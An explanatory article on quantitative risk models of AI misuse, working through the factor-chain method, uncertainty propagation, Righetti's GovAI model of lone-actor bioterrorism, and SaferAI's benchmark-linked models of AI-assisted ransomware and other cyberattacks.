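# Quantitative models of AI misuse risk and what their results depend on

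## How an estimate of misuse risk is put together

A quantitative model of AI misuse risk estimates how much harm, in deaths or money, people might do in a year with the help of AI. Its builders split an attack into stages, put a number on each stage, and multiply the numbers. Misuse here means deliberate harm by a person or group, such as a terrorist or a ransomware gang. Accidents, and AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, require other methods. The field is young, and two of its most detailed public examples date from 2025. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a biological attack by a lone individual. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both use a method much older than the AI systems they deal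 with.

### The chain of factors

Labels vary, but most of these models have the same skeleton:

yearly harm = actors × intent rate × technical success × operational success × severity

The actor count is the number of people or groups with the basic means to attempt a given attack, and the intent rate is the share of them who seriously attempt it in a given year. Multiplying the two gives attempts per year. The technical success rate is the chance that an actor masters the technical task under good conditions, with nobody trying to stop them. The operational success rate is the chance that an actor who can do the technical task also gets past real-world obstacles, including screening and the police. Severity is the harm a successful attack causes.

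Each rate applies only to people who completed the previous stage. An operational success rate of 20% means that 20% of those who have already mastered the technical task succeed at this stage, and they are probably more capable than the average person who tries. If an attacker has alternative routes, modellers calculate the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes with a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If attackers differ a lot in skill, modellers run the chain separately for each group and add up the results.

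Modellers have to judge how many steps to divide the chain into. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the paper behind SaferAI's cyber models, count attackers and attempts per attacker separately, because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. Experts also find narrow questions easier to answer. But a chain of narrow steps leaves out any route the modeller did not think of. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms at neighbouring steps, in which case multiplying the estimates gives a figure that describes no attack anyone has in mind.

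The approach comes from nuclear engineering. American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a core meltdown could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue from probability instead. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and in 1979 the commission rejected part of its findings. But the study had also traced much of the danger to minor faults rather than the dramatic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year developed largely from such faults. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the approach its standard definition of risk, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025)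 summarises as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

To account for a human adversary, terrorism analysts estimate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the likelihood that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. The five-factor chain is the same formula with threat split into actors and intent, and vulnerability split into technical and operational success. Specialists still disagree about how well the formula suits attackers, who can change their plans in response to defences.

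### Baseline, uplift and added risk

In an invented example, one million people have the basic means to attempt an attack. One in 100,000 of them seriously tries in a given year, which makes ten attempts. One attempt in ten succeeds technically, and one in five of those gets past the obstacles, so there are 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. Each successful attack kills 50 people, so the yearly harm is an average of 10 deaths.

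That figure is the baseline risk, the estimated yearly harm if attackers had little or no help from AI. Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's success, speed or reach compared with the tools already available. In the middle column below, AI triples the technical success rate. In the last column it also doubles the share of people who try.

| | Baseline | AI raises technical success | AI also raises intent |
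|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Intent rate per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Technical success | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Operational success | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total deaths per year** | **10** | **30** | **60** |
| **Deaths that AI adds** | – | **20** | **50** |

Doubling intent alone would add 10 deaths and tripling technical success alone would add 20, but doing both would add 50, because the extra attackers would also have the better tools. There is no single correct way to divide the 50 between the two effects. Uplift alone is also a poor guide to harm, because the number of deaths it adds depends on the baseline. The same tripling would add two deaths per century for an attack with a baseline of one death per century.

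Someone deciding whether to release an AI system will mostly want to know how much risk the system would add, while a health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs to know the total risk from all causes.

In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) compared each attack scenario with the same scenario in which the attacker uses AI. He took his probabilities from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks. Half of the participants used a chatbot and the internet, and the other half used only the internet. Walsh treated the accuracy score on each task as the probability of succeeding at that step of an attack, and assumed 100,000 deaths if all five steps succeeded. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, a difference of 1,200.

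Walsh offers this as a notional exercise, and it should be read only as that. A score for a written answer is not the probability of carrying out the task, and without an actor count or an intent rate, the estimate is of deaths per attempt, not per year. Raising the estimate from 500 deaths to 1,700 takes an average gain of only about 28% at each of the five steps. By Walsh's own account, the OpenAI team had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so multiplying the steps together can turn a gap that might be noise into a more than threefold increase in estimated deaths.

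### From a test score to an amount of harm

AI companies already test their systems for dangerous abilities, but Touzet and colleagues argue that the rest of the chain is still needed because a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The score bears mainly on technical success, and perhaps on some of the operational obstacles. Righetti illustrates the same gap with a hypothetical trial in which an AI system lets an extra 10% of science graduates complete a difficult laboratory task. How much likelier an epidemic would become can't be worked out from that result alone, because it also depends on how many graduates would want to cause one and how many of those the authorities would stop.

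Company safety frameworks have mostly omitted this step. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set one threshold at a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company can test for that before release, whereas nobody can measure an intent rate in a laboratory. But knowing that a model crosses the threshold doesn't show whether it would add ten deaths a year or ten thousand. At the end of 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that the frameworks of frontier AI companies generally contain thresholds for capabilities but none for the risk itself. They contrasted this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

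On July 10, 2025, the European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that companies may demonstrate compliance by other means and that the Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. The code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in English as *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

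Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2), modelling the risk with methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.3), and estimating the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). Together, these commitments closely match Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. An appendix lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk.

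The Code does not require a numerical estimate of risk. Under Measure 3.4, a signatory may give a percentage range alongside a range of damage in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also enough. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to judge whether a risk is acceptable using tiers defined by what the model can do, and risk estimates are an optional addition. A signatory could therefore follow the Code without calculating an expected number of deaths. This might change if quantitative models become the accepted standard, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods.

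### Ranges, and what happens when they multiply

In real cases, nobody knows these factors exactly, so modellers give each one a range. This is usually a 90% interval, which the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Overconfident estimators make their intervals too narrow.

Modellers can start from records for some factors, such as the number of science graduates. For others they rely mainly on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from specialists or forecasters. SaferAI follows a protocol called IDEA, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and estimate again. The organisers then combine the second-round estimates. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. This format is meant to curb overconfidence. Modellers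 can also ask for estimates of the overall risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, under various assumptions about what AI can do.

Elicited numbers are hard to check. Murray and colleagues tested their baseline figures by sending twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three false ones. This gives some reassurance that a reviewer would catch gross errors, but they tested only one expert.

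For a quantity that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a common choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Suppose that the intent rate in the invented example has a 90% interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The median, with half the probability on either side, is 1 in 100,000. The mean is higher, because an error on the high side is much larger in absolute terms than an error on the low side. The formula is

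mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, here ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4. The mean comes out at roughly 2.7 times the median. Log-normals are convenient in these models because the product of independent log-normals is another log-normal. They fit probabilities less well, since nothing keeps a log-normal below 100%. SaferAI avoids the problem by using beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and a related family called PERT for quantities such as costs.

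Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges for the individual factors. A computer draws a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats the process. Righetti did this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is.

This example keeps the baseline of 10 deaths a year and the actor count of one million, but makes the intent rate and the severity each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the two success rates each uncertain by a factor of three. Multiplying the four high ends together gives 9,000 deaths a year, which is far too high an upper limit because all four factors would have to be near their extremes at once. If the factors are independent log-normals, the 90% interval for the product runs from about 0.3 to 370 deaths a year, with the median still at 10 and a mean of about 110.

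About 86% of the draws fall below that mean, and the highest 5% contribute about 70% of it. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large outcomes account for most of the average. Righetti found the same pattern in records of natural epidemics, where a small chance of more than 100 million deaths accounts for much of the mean.

The median better describes a typical draw, while a cost-benefit analysis needs the mean because it has to count rare disasters at their full size. If AI triples the technical success rate, it adds 20 deaths a year by the median and about 220 by the mean, so two correct readings of the same model can give headline figures that differ elevenfold.

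The interval from 0.3 to 370 also reflects only uncertainty about the factors. Even if every factor were known exactly, the hypothetical attack would kill nobody in most years and 50 people in roughly one year out of five. SaferAI's simulations likewise vary the estimated averages but leave out random variation between events. Murray and colleagues warn that their totals are therefore likely to be too low where losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

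## A worked model of lone-actor biological attack

Righetti's GovAI model applies the chain of factors to one type of attack, a lone actor deliberately starting an epidemic. He estimates the baseline risk, then re-estimates it for two hypothetical cases in which AI systems have passed specified tests of dangerous ability.

A lone actor here means an individual or a group of up to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", fits this definition, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo does not, because more than five of its members worked on weapons of mass destruction. An epidemic means an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, so COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu both count.

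Righetti focused on lone actors partly because they are among the people least able to carry out such an attack today, so AI could help them most. State weapons programmes already employ experts. He focused on epidemics because other biological attacks rarely reach the same scale. By the count he cites, terrorists' biological attacks killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. Without contagion, averaging even 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten attacks a year that each killed more than 100 people, and he expects societies to strengthen their defences after the first few.

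### Six parameters and three groups

The model multiplies six numbers:

yearly deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of actors, L (for "laboratory") the technical success rate, O the operational success rate and R (for "radicalization") the intent rate. To count towards R, a person must put at least a month of effort into the attempt in a given year. Righetti splits severity into E, the chance that a release escalates into an epidemic, and D, the number of deaths if it does.

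He puts capability before intent. The order does not change the product, but it gives a useful intermediate figure, A × L × O, which is the number of people who could carry out the attack if they wanted to. Multiplying that by R gives the expected number of releases per year. The calculation excludes attempts by people who lack the ability.

Righetti runs the chain separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Each count includes only people who could afford the attempt. He acknowledges that he could have sorted people by wealth or personal drive, but researchers on bioterrorism mostly argue about expertise, and governments publish good data on degrees. The groups differ in their first four parameters but share the last two, so he assumes that a trained biologist's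 attack would be no more likely to spread and no deadlier than an amateur's. Several of the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model disputed this.

### The baseline

These are the point values from Righetti's results tables. The last two columns follow from them by multiplication.

| Group | Actors | Technical success | Operational success | Intent rate per million per year | Releases per year | Share of risk |
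|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 74% |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 | 19% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 6% |

Of the 150,000 biologists, 20% could master the technical task and 67% of those could get past the real-world obstacles, which leaves 20,100 capable people. At an intent rate of 0.3 per million, they account for 0.0060 releases a year. The same steps leave 52,000 capable STEM graduates, but their intent rate is a tenth as high, so they add only 0.0016. Everyone else adds 0.0005. The total is 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years.

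Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% a year. Righetti reports 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. A small difference is expected because his figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation over the full ranges. The estimates of the number of capable people differ more. The point values give 124,000 and he reports 89,000, though 124,000 falls within his interval of 23,000 to 405,000.

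Biologists make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model but contribute about three quarters of the baseline risk, because the model assigns them high values on three parameters. A biologist is 20 times as likely as a STEM graduate to master the technical task, about two and a half times as likely to get past the obstacles afterwards, and ten times as likely to try. The evidence is by far the thinnest for the last parameter, the intent rate.

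The 20% chance of an epidemic is also a rounded product. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic is among those already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it spreads. The product is 16%, and using that figure would lower the baseline to 0.13%. He relies heavily on private conversations with experts and gives less detail here than for the other parameters because he considers the subject too sensitive, so readers can't check much of his reasoning.

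For comparison, he cites a median of about 0.3% a year from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Its respondents estimated the risk of epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, which should make the figure lower than his, but they also counted epidemics that start with a laboratory accident, which should make it higher.

### What the AI scenarios assume

Righetti defines his scenarios by the results of tests that somebody could run. An AI system crosses the first threshold, "AI Lab Coach", if a randomised trial finds that it raises the share of STEM graduates who complete the whole laboratory task within three months by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. He specifies a trial with 100 graduates, a basic laboratory and a budget of $100,000. One group uses the best AI systems available at the time, in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions. The control group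 has the internet and AI systems of roughly 2023 quality.

The ten points measure the improvement over a control group using the tools of 2023. A company that compared its new model with last year's would measure a different and probably smaller quantity, and couldn't use the result directly in this calculation.

The second threshold, "AI Ops Coach", concerns planning. STEM graduates spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI help, and a panel of judges appointed by the US national security community scores it. The system crosses the threshold if the average score is 7 out of 9 ("satisfactory"). The scoring scale comes from a 2023 study by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, in which teams of three using only the internet averaged 3.5.

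In the first scenario, AI has crossed both thresholds. The laboratory trial directly supports only one change to the model, the rise in STEM graduates' technical success rate from 1% to 11%. Righetti bases the other changes on his own judgement. He doubles the biologists' technical success rate, reasoning that a system able to teach novices would also help experts, though by less. He raises the rate for everyone else from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubles the intent rate for the two less expert groups, because more people might try if they knew that AI had made success more likely.

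The scenario is named partly after operational coaching, yet it leaves the operational success rates unchanged. Righetti's reasoning is that two effects roughly cancel. At baseline, the few novices who master the laboratory task are unusually able, so they also do fairly well at the next stage. When AI helps many more people through the laboratory stage, their average ability is lower, and the operational coaching makes up for the difference. This is plausible, but it means that the headline result includes no separate estimate of what AI help with operations would add.

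| Group | Technical success | Operational success | Intent rate per million per year | Releases per year | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0121 | 21% |
| STEM graduates | 11% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.0343 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.0104 | 18% |

The actor counts do not change. The expected number of releases is now 0.057 a year, or about one every 18 years. If each release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk is 1.14%. Righetti reports 1.05%, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 12.75%.

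The biologists' contribution has doubled in absolute terms, but their share of the risk has fallen from about three quarters to about a fifth. STEM graduates without specialist training now contribute about three fifths. Most of the risk in this scenario comes from people who have never worked in a biology laboratory, and there are more than a hundred times as many of them to monitor as there are people in those laboratories. A security policy built around the baseline might concentrate on vetting laboratory workers, which would leave most of this risk unaddressed.

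In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people are non-biologists, and Righetti assumes they are much less likely to attempt an attack.

Only part of the increase depends on the trial result, and the rest comes from adjustments he made by judgement. If only the STEM graduates' technical success changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. Raising technical success for the other two groups as well takes it to 0.69%, and doubling the intent rates takes it to 1.14%. So even a perfectly executed trial with exactly the specified result would support only a threefold increase on its own. The sevenfold increase also requires assumptions about people who were not in the trial and about motives that it did not measure.

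The intervals with and without AI overlap a good deal, and the top of the baseline interval (1.4%) is higher than the central estimate with AI (1.05%). This overlap doesn't cast doubt on the increase, because most of the uncertainty is common to both estimates. If the true intent rate is very low, for instance, both estimates fall together. Within the model, AI that crosses these thresholds always raises the risk, but the model can't show whether the risk is negligible in both cases.

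### Two slips in the operational figures

The results tables label the model's operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation uses the figures as success rates. Read literally, the label would mean that the authorities stop 67% of capable biologists and only 26% of capable amateurs, whereas Righetti argues that biologists are better placed to get past the obstacles. The literal reading would barely change the baseline total, giving 0.18% a year, but in the AI scenario it would give 2.7%, more than twice the reported figure.

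The other slip is in the success rate for non-biologists at the operational stage. Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices in general would succeed at this stage, and writes that he raises this to 50% for those who have already mastered the technical task. His parameter table gives 26%, with an interval from 10% to 70%, and the reported results fit 26%. The table in his executive summary gives 33%. The 26% may have come from the curve fitting, because a log-normal with that interval has its median at the geometric midpoint of 10% and 70%, which is about 26%.

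With 50%, the baseline rises only to 0.20%, because biologists account for most of it. The AI scenario rises from 1.14% to almost 2%. That increase is small compared with the width of the interval, but it nearly doubles the central estimate, which is the figure people quote.

### Deaths per year

In Righetti's model, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His second scenario adds a third threshold, "Virus Discovery". A system crosses it if a team of experts, testing the system in a secure setting, produces a design that most members of a government-appointed panel judge likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. For this scenario, he raises the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million, with an upper end of 100 million, but keeps the number of capable people the same.

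| | Baseline | AI Lab and Ops Coach | With Virus Discovery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| 90% interval for deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 4,000 to 985,000 |
| Value of the added deaths | – | about $100 billion | about $440 billion |

Most of the increase from 14,000 deaths to 52,000 comes from the fourfold rise in the death toll per epidemic, since the yearly chance of an epidemic barely changes. The 1.3% yearly chance is the furthest of the three in the table from 1.7%, the product of the point values.

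The reported deaths also differ from what the point values imply. At baseline, 0.16% of 2.5 million is about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the reported 2,000, and the gap is also twofold in the first AI scenario. This is probably because Righetti reports the median of his simulations, whereas 2.5 million is close to the mean of a log-normal distribution with his range. He calls the results "expected deaths", a term that normally refers to a mean.

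He converts the added deaths to dollars at $8.75 million each, a figure based on what US government agencies use to value a statistical life. Twelve thousand added deaths come to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. The estimate leaves out illness, lost schooling and lost economic output.

Summaries of the work also give different headline numbers. GovAI's web page for the report gives Righetti's result as an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. Both versions show a roughly sixfold or sevenfold increase, so they agree more closely on the relative effect of AI than on the absolute level of risk.

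### Would this count as severe harm?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds by capability, but it also defines "severe harm". In the 2025 version that Righetti quotes, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. He concludes that both of his AI scenarios meet this definition.

The first scenario meets the threshold for deaths, with 12,000 added per year. It falls short of the threshold for money, which is hundreds of billions of dollars, because its total is $100 billion and that sum is a valuation of lost lives, not economic damage in the usual sense. The second scenario, with 50,000 added deaths, easily meets the threshold for deaths and would meet the one for money if the valuation of lives counted.

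The comparison is also difficult because OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome is, while 12,000 deaths a year is an average over many years, in almost all of which nobody dies. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and would be severe by this definition, whether its yearly probability were 1% or one in a billion. Righetti chose to compare the definition with a yearly average, which is sensible because otherwise any conceivable route to an epidemic would qualify. But the baseline of 2,000 deaths a year without advanced AI also amounts to "thousands", so the test makes sense only for the deaths that AI adds. Near the low ends of his two intervals, AI adds roughly 1,000 deaths a year.

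He concludes that crossing these thresholds would call for specific safeguards on AI systems. But he also thinks that tens of thousands of deaths a year, though grave, have to compete for attention with natural pandemics and other causes of death. He places the baseline risk well below other public health priorities.

### What the model leaves out

The model excludes states, organised groups of more than five people, non-contagious agents and accidents. States and larger groups might gain from the same AI capabilities, and they start with more money and expertise. Righetti also accepts that a well-funded group could kill as many people with a large attack using a non-contagious agent as an epidemic would. Because of these omissions, he suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach a given level of ability.

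That reading holds only for AI systems without safeguards. The scenario figures are "pre-mitigation", meaning they assume unrestricted access to the system and no new defences. An AI system released with effective safeguards would add less risk from lone actors than the model estimates, and the risk from the omitted attackers might or might not make up the difference. The figure of 12,000 added deaths could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of a real product's total risk.

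Righetti left out mitigations so that decision-makers could use the results to judge what safeguards are worth. If AI without safeguards would add 12,000 deaths a year through lone actors, a safeguard that removed half of the added risk would prevent about 6,000 deaths a year. At his valuation, preventing them would be worth about $50 billion a year, which decision-makers could weigh against the safeguard's costs to legitimate researchers.

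## Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so a model of AI-assisted cyberattack can draw on far more data than Righetti had for epidemics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's nine models, each of which estimates the damage from one kind of attack in dollars per year. The models represent AI capability by scores on two public benchmarks, so the same model can give estimates for weaker and stronger AI systems.

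### Nine scenarios

All nine models use the same four factors:

yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per attack

An actor here is a person or group already carrying out this kind of attack, so the number of actors already accounts for the intent rate. The chance of success covers both technical and operational success.

The team built scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then kept those that were common in the past, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. It grades attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs to the top cyber units of leading states. The last column below gives the estimated effect of the best AI available in late 2025.

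| Attack | Attacker | Effect of AI on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | Lone amateur | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Increase |
| Stealing login details for sale | One to three people | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Ten-person syndicate | Increase |
| Ransomware, small and medium-sized firms | Ten-person syndicate | Increase |
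| Ransomware, large firms | Ten-person syndicate | Decrease |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | State-level group | Increase |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | State-level group | Increase |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | Top unit of a leading state | Decrease |

To estimate the chance of success, the team divides each attack into tactics, such as gaining entry or copying data out, using the 14 listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Each model has one probability per tactic, and an attack succeeds only if every included tactic does. Each attack counts as either a success or a failure, even if the intruder steals only half the data. The team decided against modelling one typical computer network in detail because data on specific networks is scarce and the experts would have had too many questions to answer.

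### A baseline for one ransomware scenario

In the team's most fully documented scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data and encrypts its files. The gang then demands an average of about $100,000 to unlock the files and keep the data private. It is an "affiliate", meaning it uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator.

No register of such gangs exists, so the team estimated their number by narrowing down a larger group. It assumed that eight large operators have 700 affiliates between them and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. It then kept only the gangs that attack firms of this size (40%), both encrypt and steal data (40% of those), and get in through software flaws (29% of those). This left about ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.

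Several of these shares could easily be different. For example, published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve stolen data range from 30% to 96%, and the team chose 40% because the source for that figure measured the quantity they could use most directly. The team also assumed eight active operators where its sources indicated about 80, though the three largest carry out about half of all attacks.

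The most likely number of attempts is 200 per gang per year, with a range from 75 to 500. Two preparatory steps always succeed in the model. The other ten have these baseline values:

| Step | Low | Most likely | High | Left from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining entry | 25% | 60% | 90% | 600 |
| Running code | 20% | 50% | 90% | 300 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% | 210 |
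| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% | 179 |
| Reaching other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | 116 |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% | 104 |
| Keeping control remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% | 94 |
| Copying data out | 70% | 85% | 90% | 80 |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% | 64 |
| Getting paid | 15% | 30% | 50% | 19 |

With the most likely values, ten gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 128 succeed technically and 38 end in payment. The payments, at $100,000 each, total $3.8 million, and the model adds the victims' recovery costs. Ransomware victims worldwide paid more than $1 billion in 2023, according to a Chainalysis report that Murray and colleagues cite, so this scenario covers well under 1% of all ransom payments. They acknowledge that they often narrowed a scenario to make it more accurate, and that estimating total cyber risk would take many more models.

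The simulation draws from a distribution fitted to each range, so its average is not the product of the most likely values. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team uses a PERT distribution. If the lowest value is a, the most likely m and the highest b, its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

With a minimum of 1 gang, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean would be 13.5, about a third above 10. The fitted mean should be slightly higher because the team treats 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, not as absolute limits.

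The number of attempts is especially hard to estimate because attackers do not publish their failures and definitions of an attempt vary between sources. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If 3,000 people made them, each would have made about 160,000, so the figure may include every phishing email or automated scan.

The team therefore compared three rough estimates. Staff time would allow about 150 attempts a year. Records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year, which implies 350 attempts per gang if 10% succeed. A gang that needs one payment a month to stay motivated would have to make 400 attempts.

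The last two figures use a 10% rate of technical success, but the steps in the table multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures become roughly 550 and 630, both above the team's range. The record-based estimate could instead be too high, because it treats an affiliate as one person, whereas the actor count treats an affiliate as a whole gang. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, had about three victims per affiliate per year. If those affiliates were gangs, each made perhaps 30 to 50 attempts a year, which is below the team's range. Court records better support the team's reading of an affiliate as one person, since two convicted individuals had each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year.

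As in Righetti's model, an error in the baseline affects the total more than the ratio between risk with AI and risk without it.

### Connecting benchmark scores to the factors

The team builds each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show which other quantities that distribution depends on. In these networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors.

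In an invented example, attackers gain entry 60% of the time with an AI system that can't solve a benchmark task and 75% of the time with one that can. A user who knows that attackers have the stronger system sets the benchmark score to match and gets an estimate of 75%. A user who thinks there is a 70% chance that they have it gets 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 60%, or 70.5%.

For an attack with n steps and a benchmark score B, the network calculates

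P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here P(s₂ | s₁, B) is the probability that an attacker who has completed step 1 also completes step 2. A failed step ends the attack, so nobody has to estimate what happens afterwards. This saves a lot of work, but the network cannot be used to calculate some things that a full Bayesian network could, such as how success at one step changes the probability of success at another. In use, the network is the familiar product of factors, with an adjustable level of AI ability.

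Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking contests, and BountyBench is built from real software flaws whose finders were rewarded for them. The team selected ten tasks from each. For every task, estimators imagined an AI system that could solve it and everything easier, then estimated what value a given factor would take.

This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, the researchers used the time the fastest human team needed to solve each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so they combined four rankings made by a language model and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

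Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team had came from an OpenAI coding agent running the o3 model, which found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added these ranks to get 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The "current AI" setting in the results therefore represents a system with different abilities from the agent that was tested.

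### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. The nine considered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which left ten factors. Each expert had to estimate every factor for five benchmark tasks and give reasons, which meant 50 estimates in each of the IDEA protocol's two rounds.

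Their disagreements were often about whether technical skill was the real obstacle. Some argued that AI would not create many new gangs because the hard part is being accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, but it was unclear whether victims would take an unknown gang's threats seriously.

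Experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. In earlier systems, such abilities tended to improve together. But some experts thought that newer training methods had weakened this link, so a system could become excellent at technical work without writing much more persuasively.

They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, than over probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that the probability of technical success has an upper limit, while the number of gangs or attempts does not. Four of the nine technical steps in the table stay at their baseline values, so even if AI made the other five certain to succeed, that probability could rise only from 6.4% to about 59%, or ninefold.

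A few answers suggest estimating carefully was hard. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task from easiest to hardest. The team also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This check measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong.

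Repeating the exercise for nine scenarios would have been slow and expensive, so the team simulated experts with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist, and prompted it for estimates under each one. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. For eight of the nine scenarios, all the estimates of AI's effect come from this procedure.

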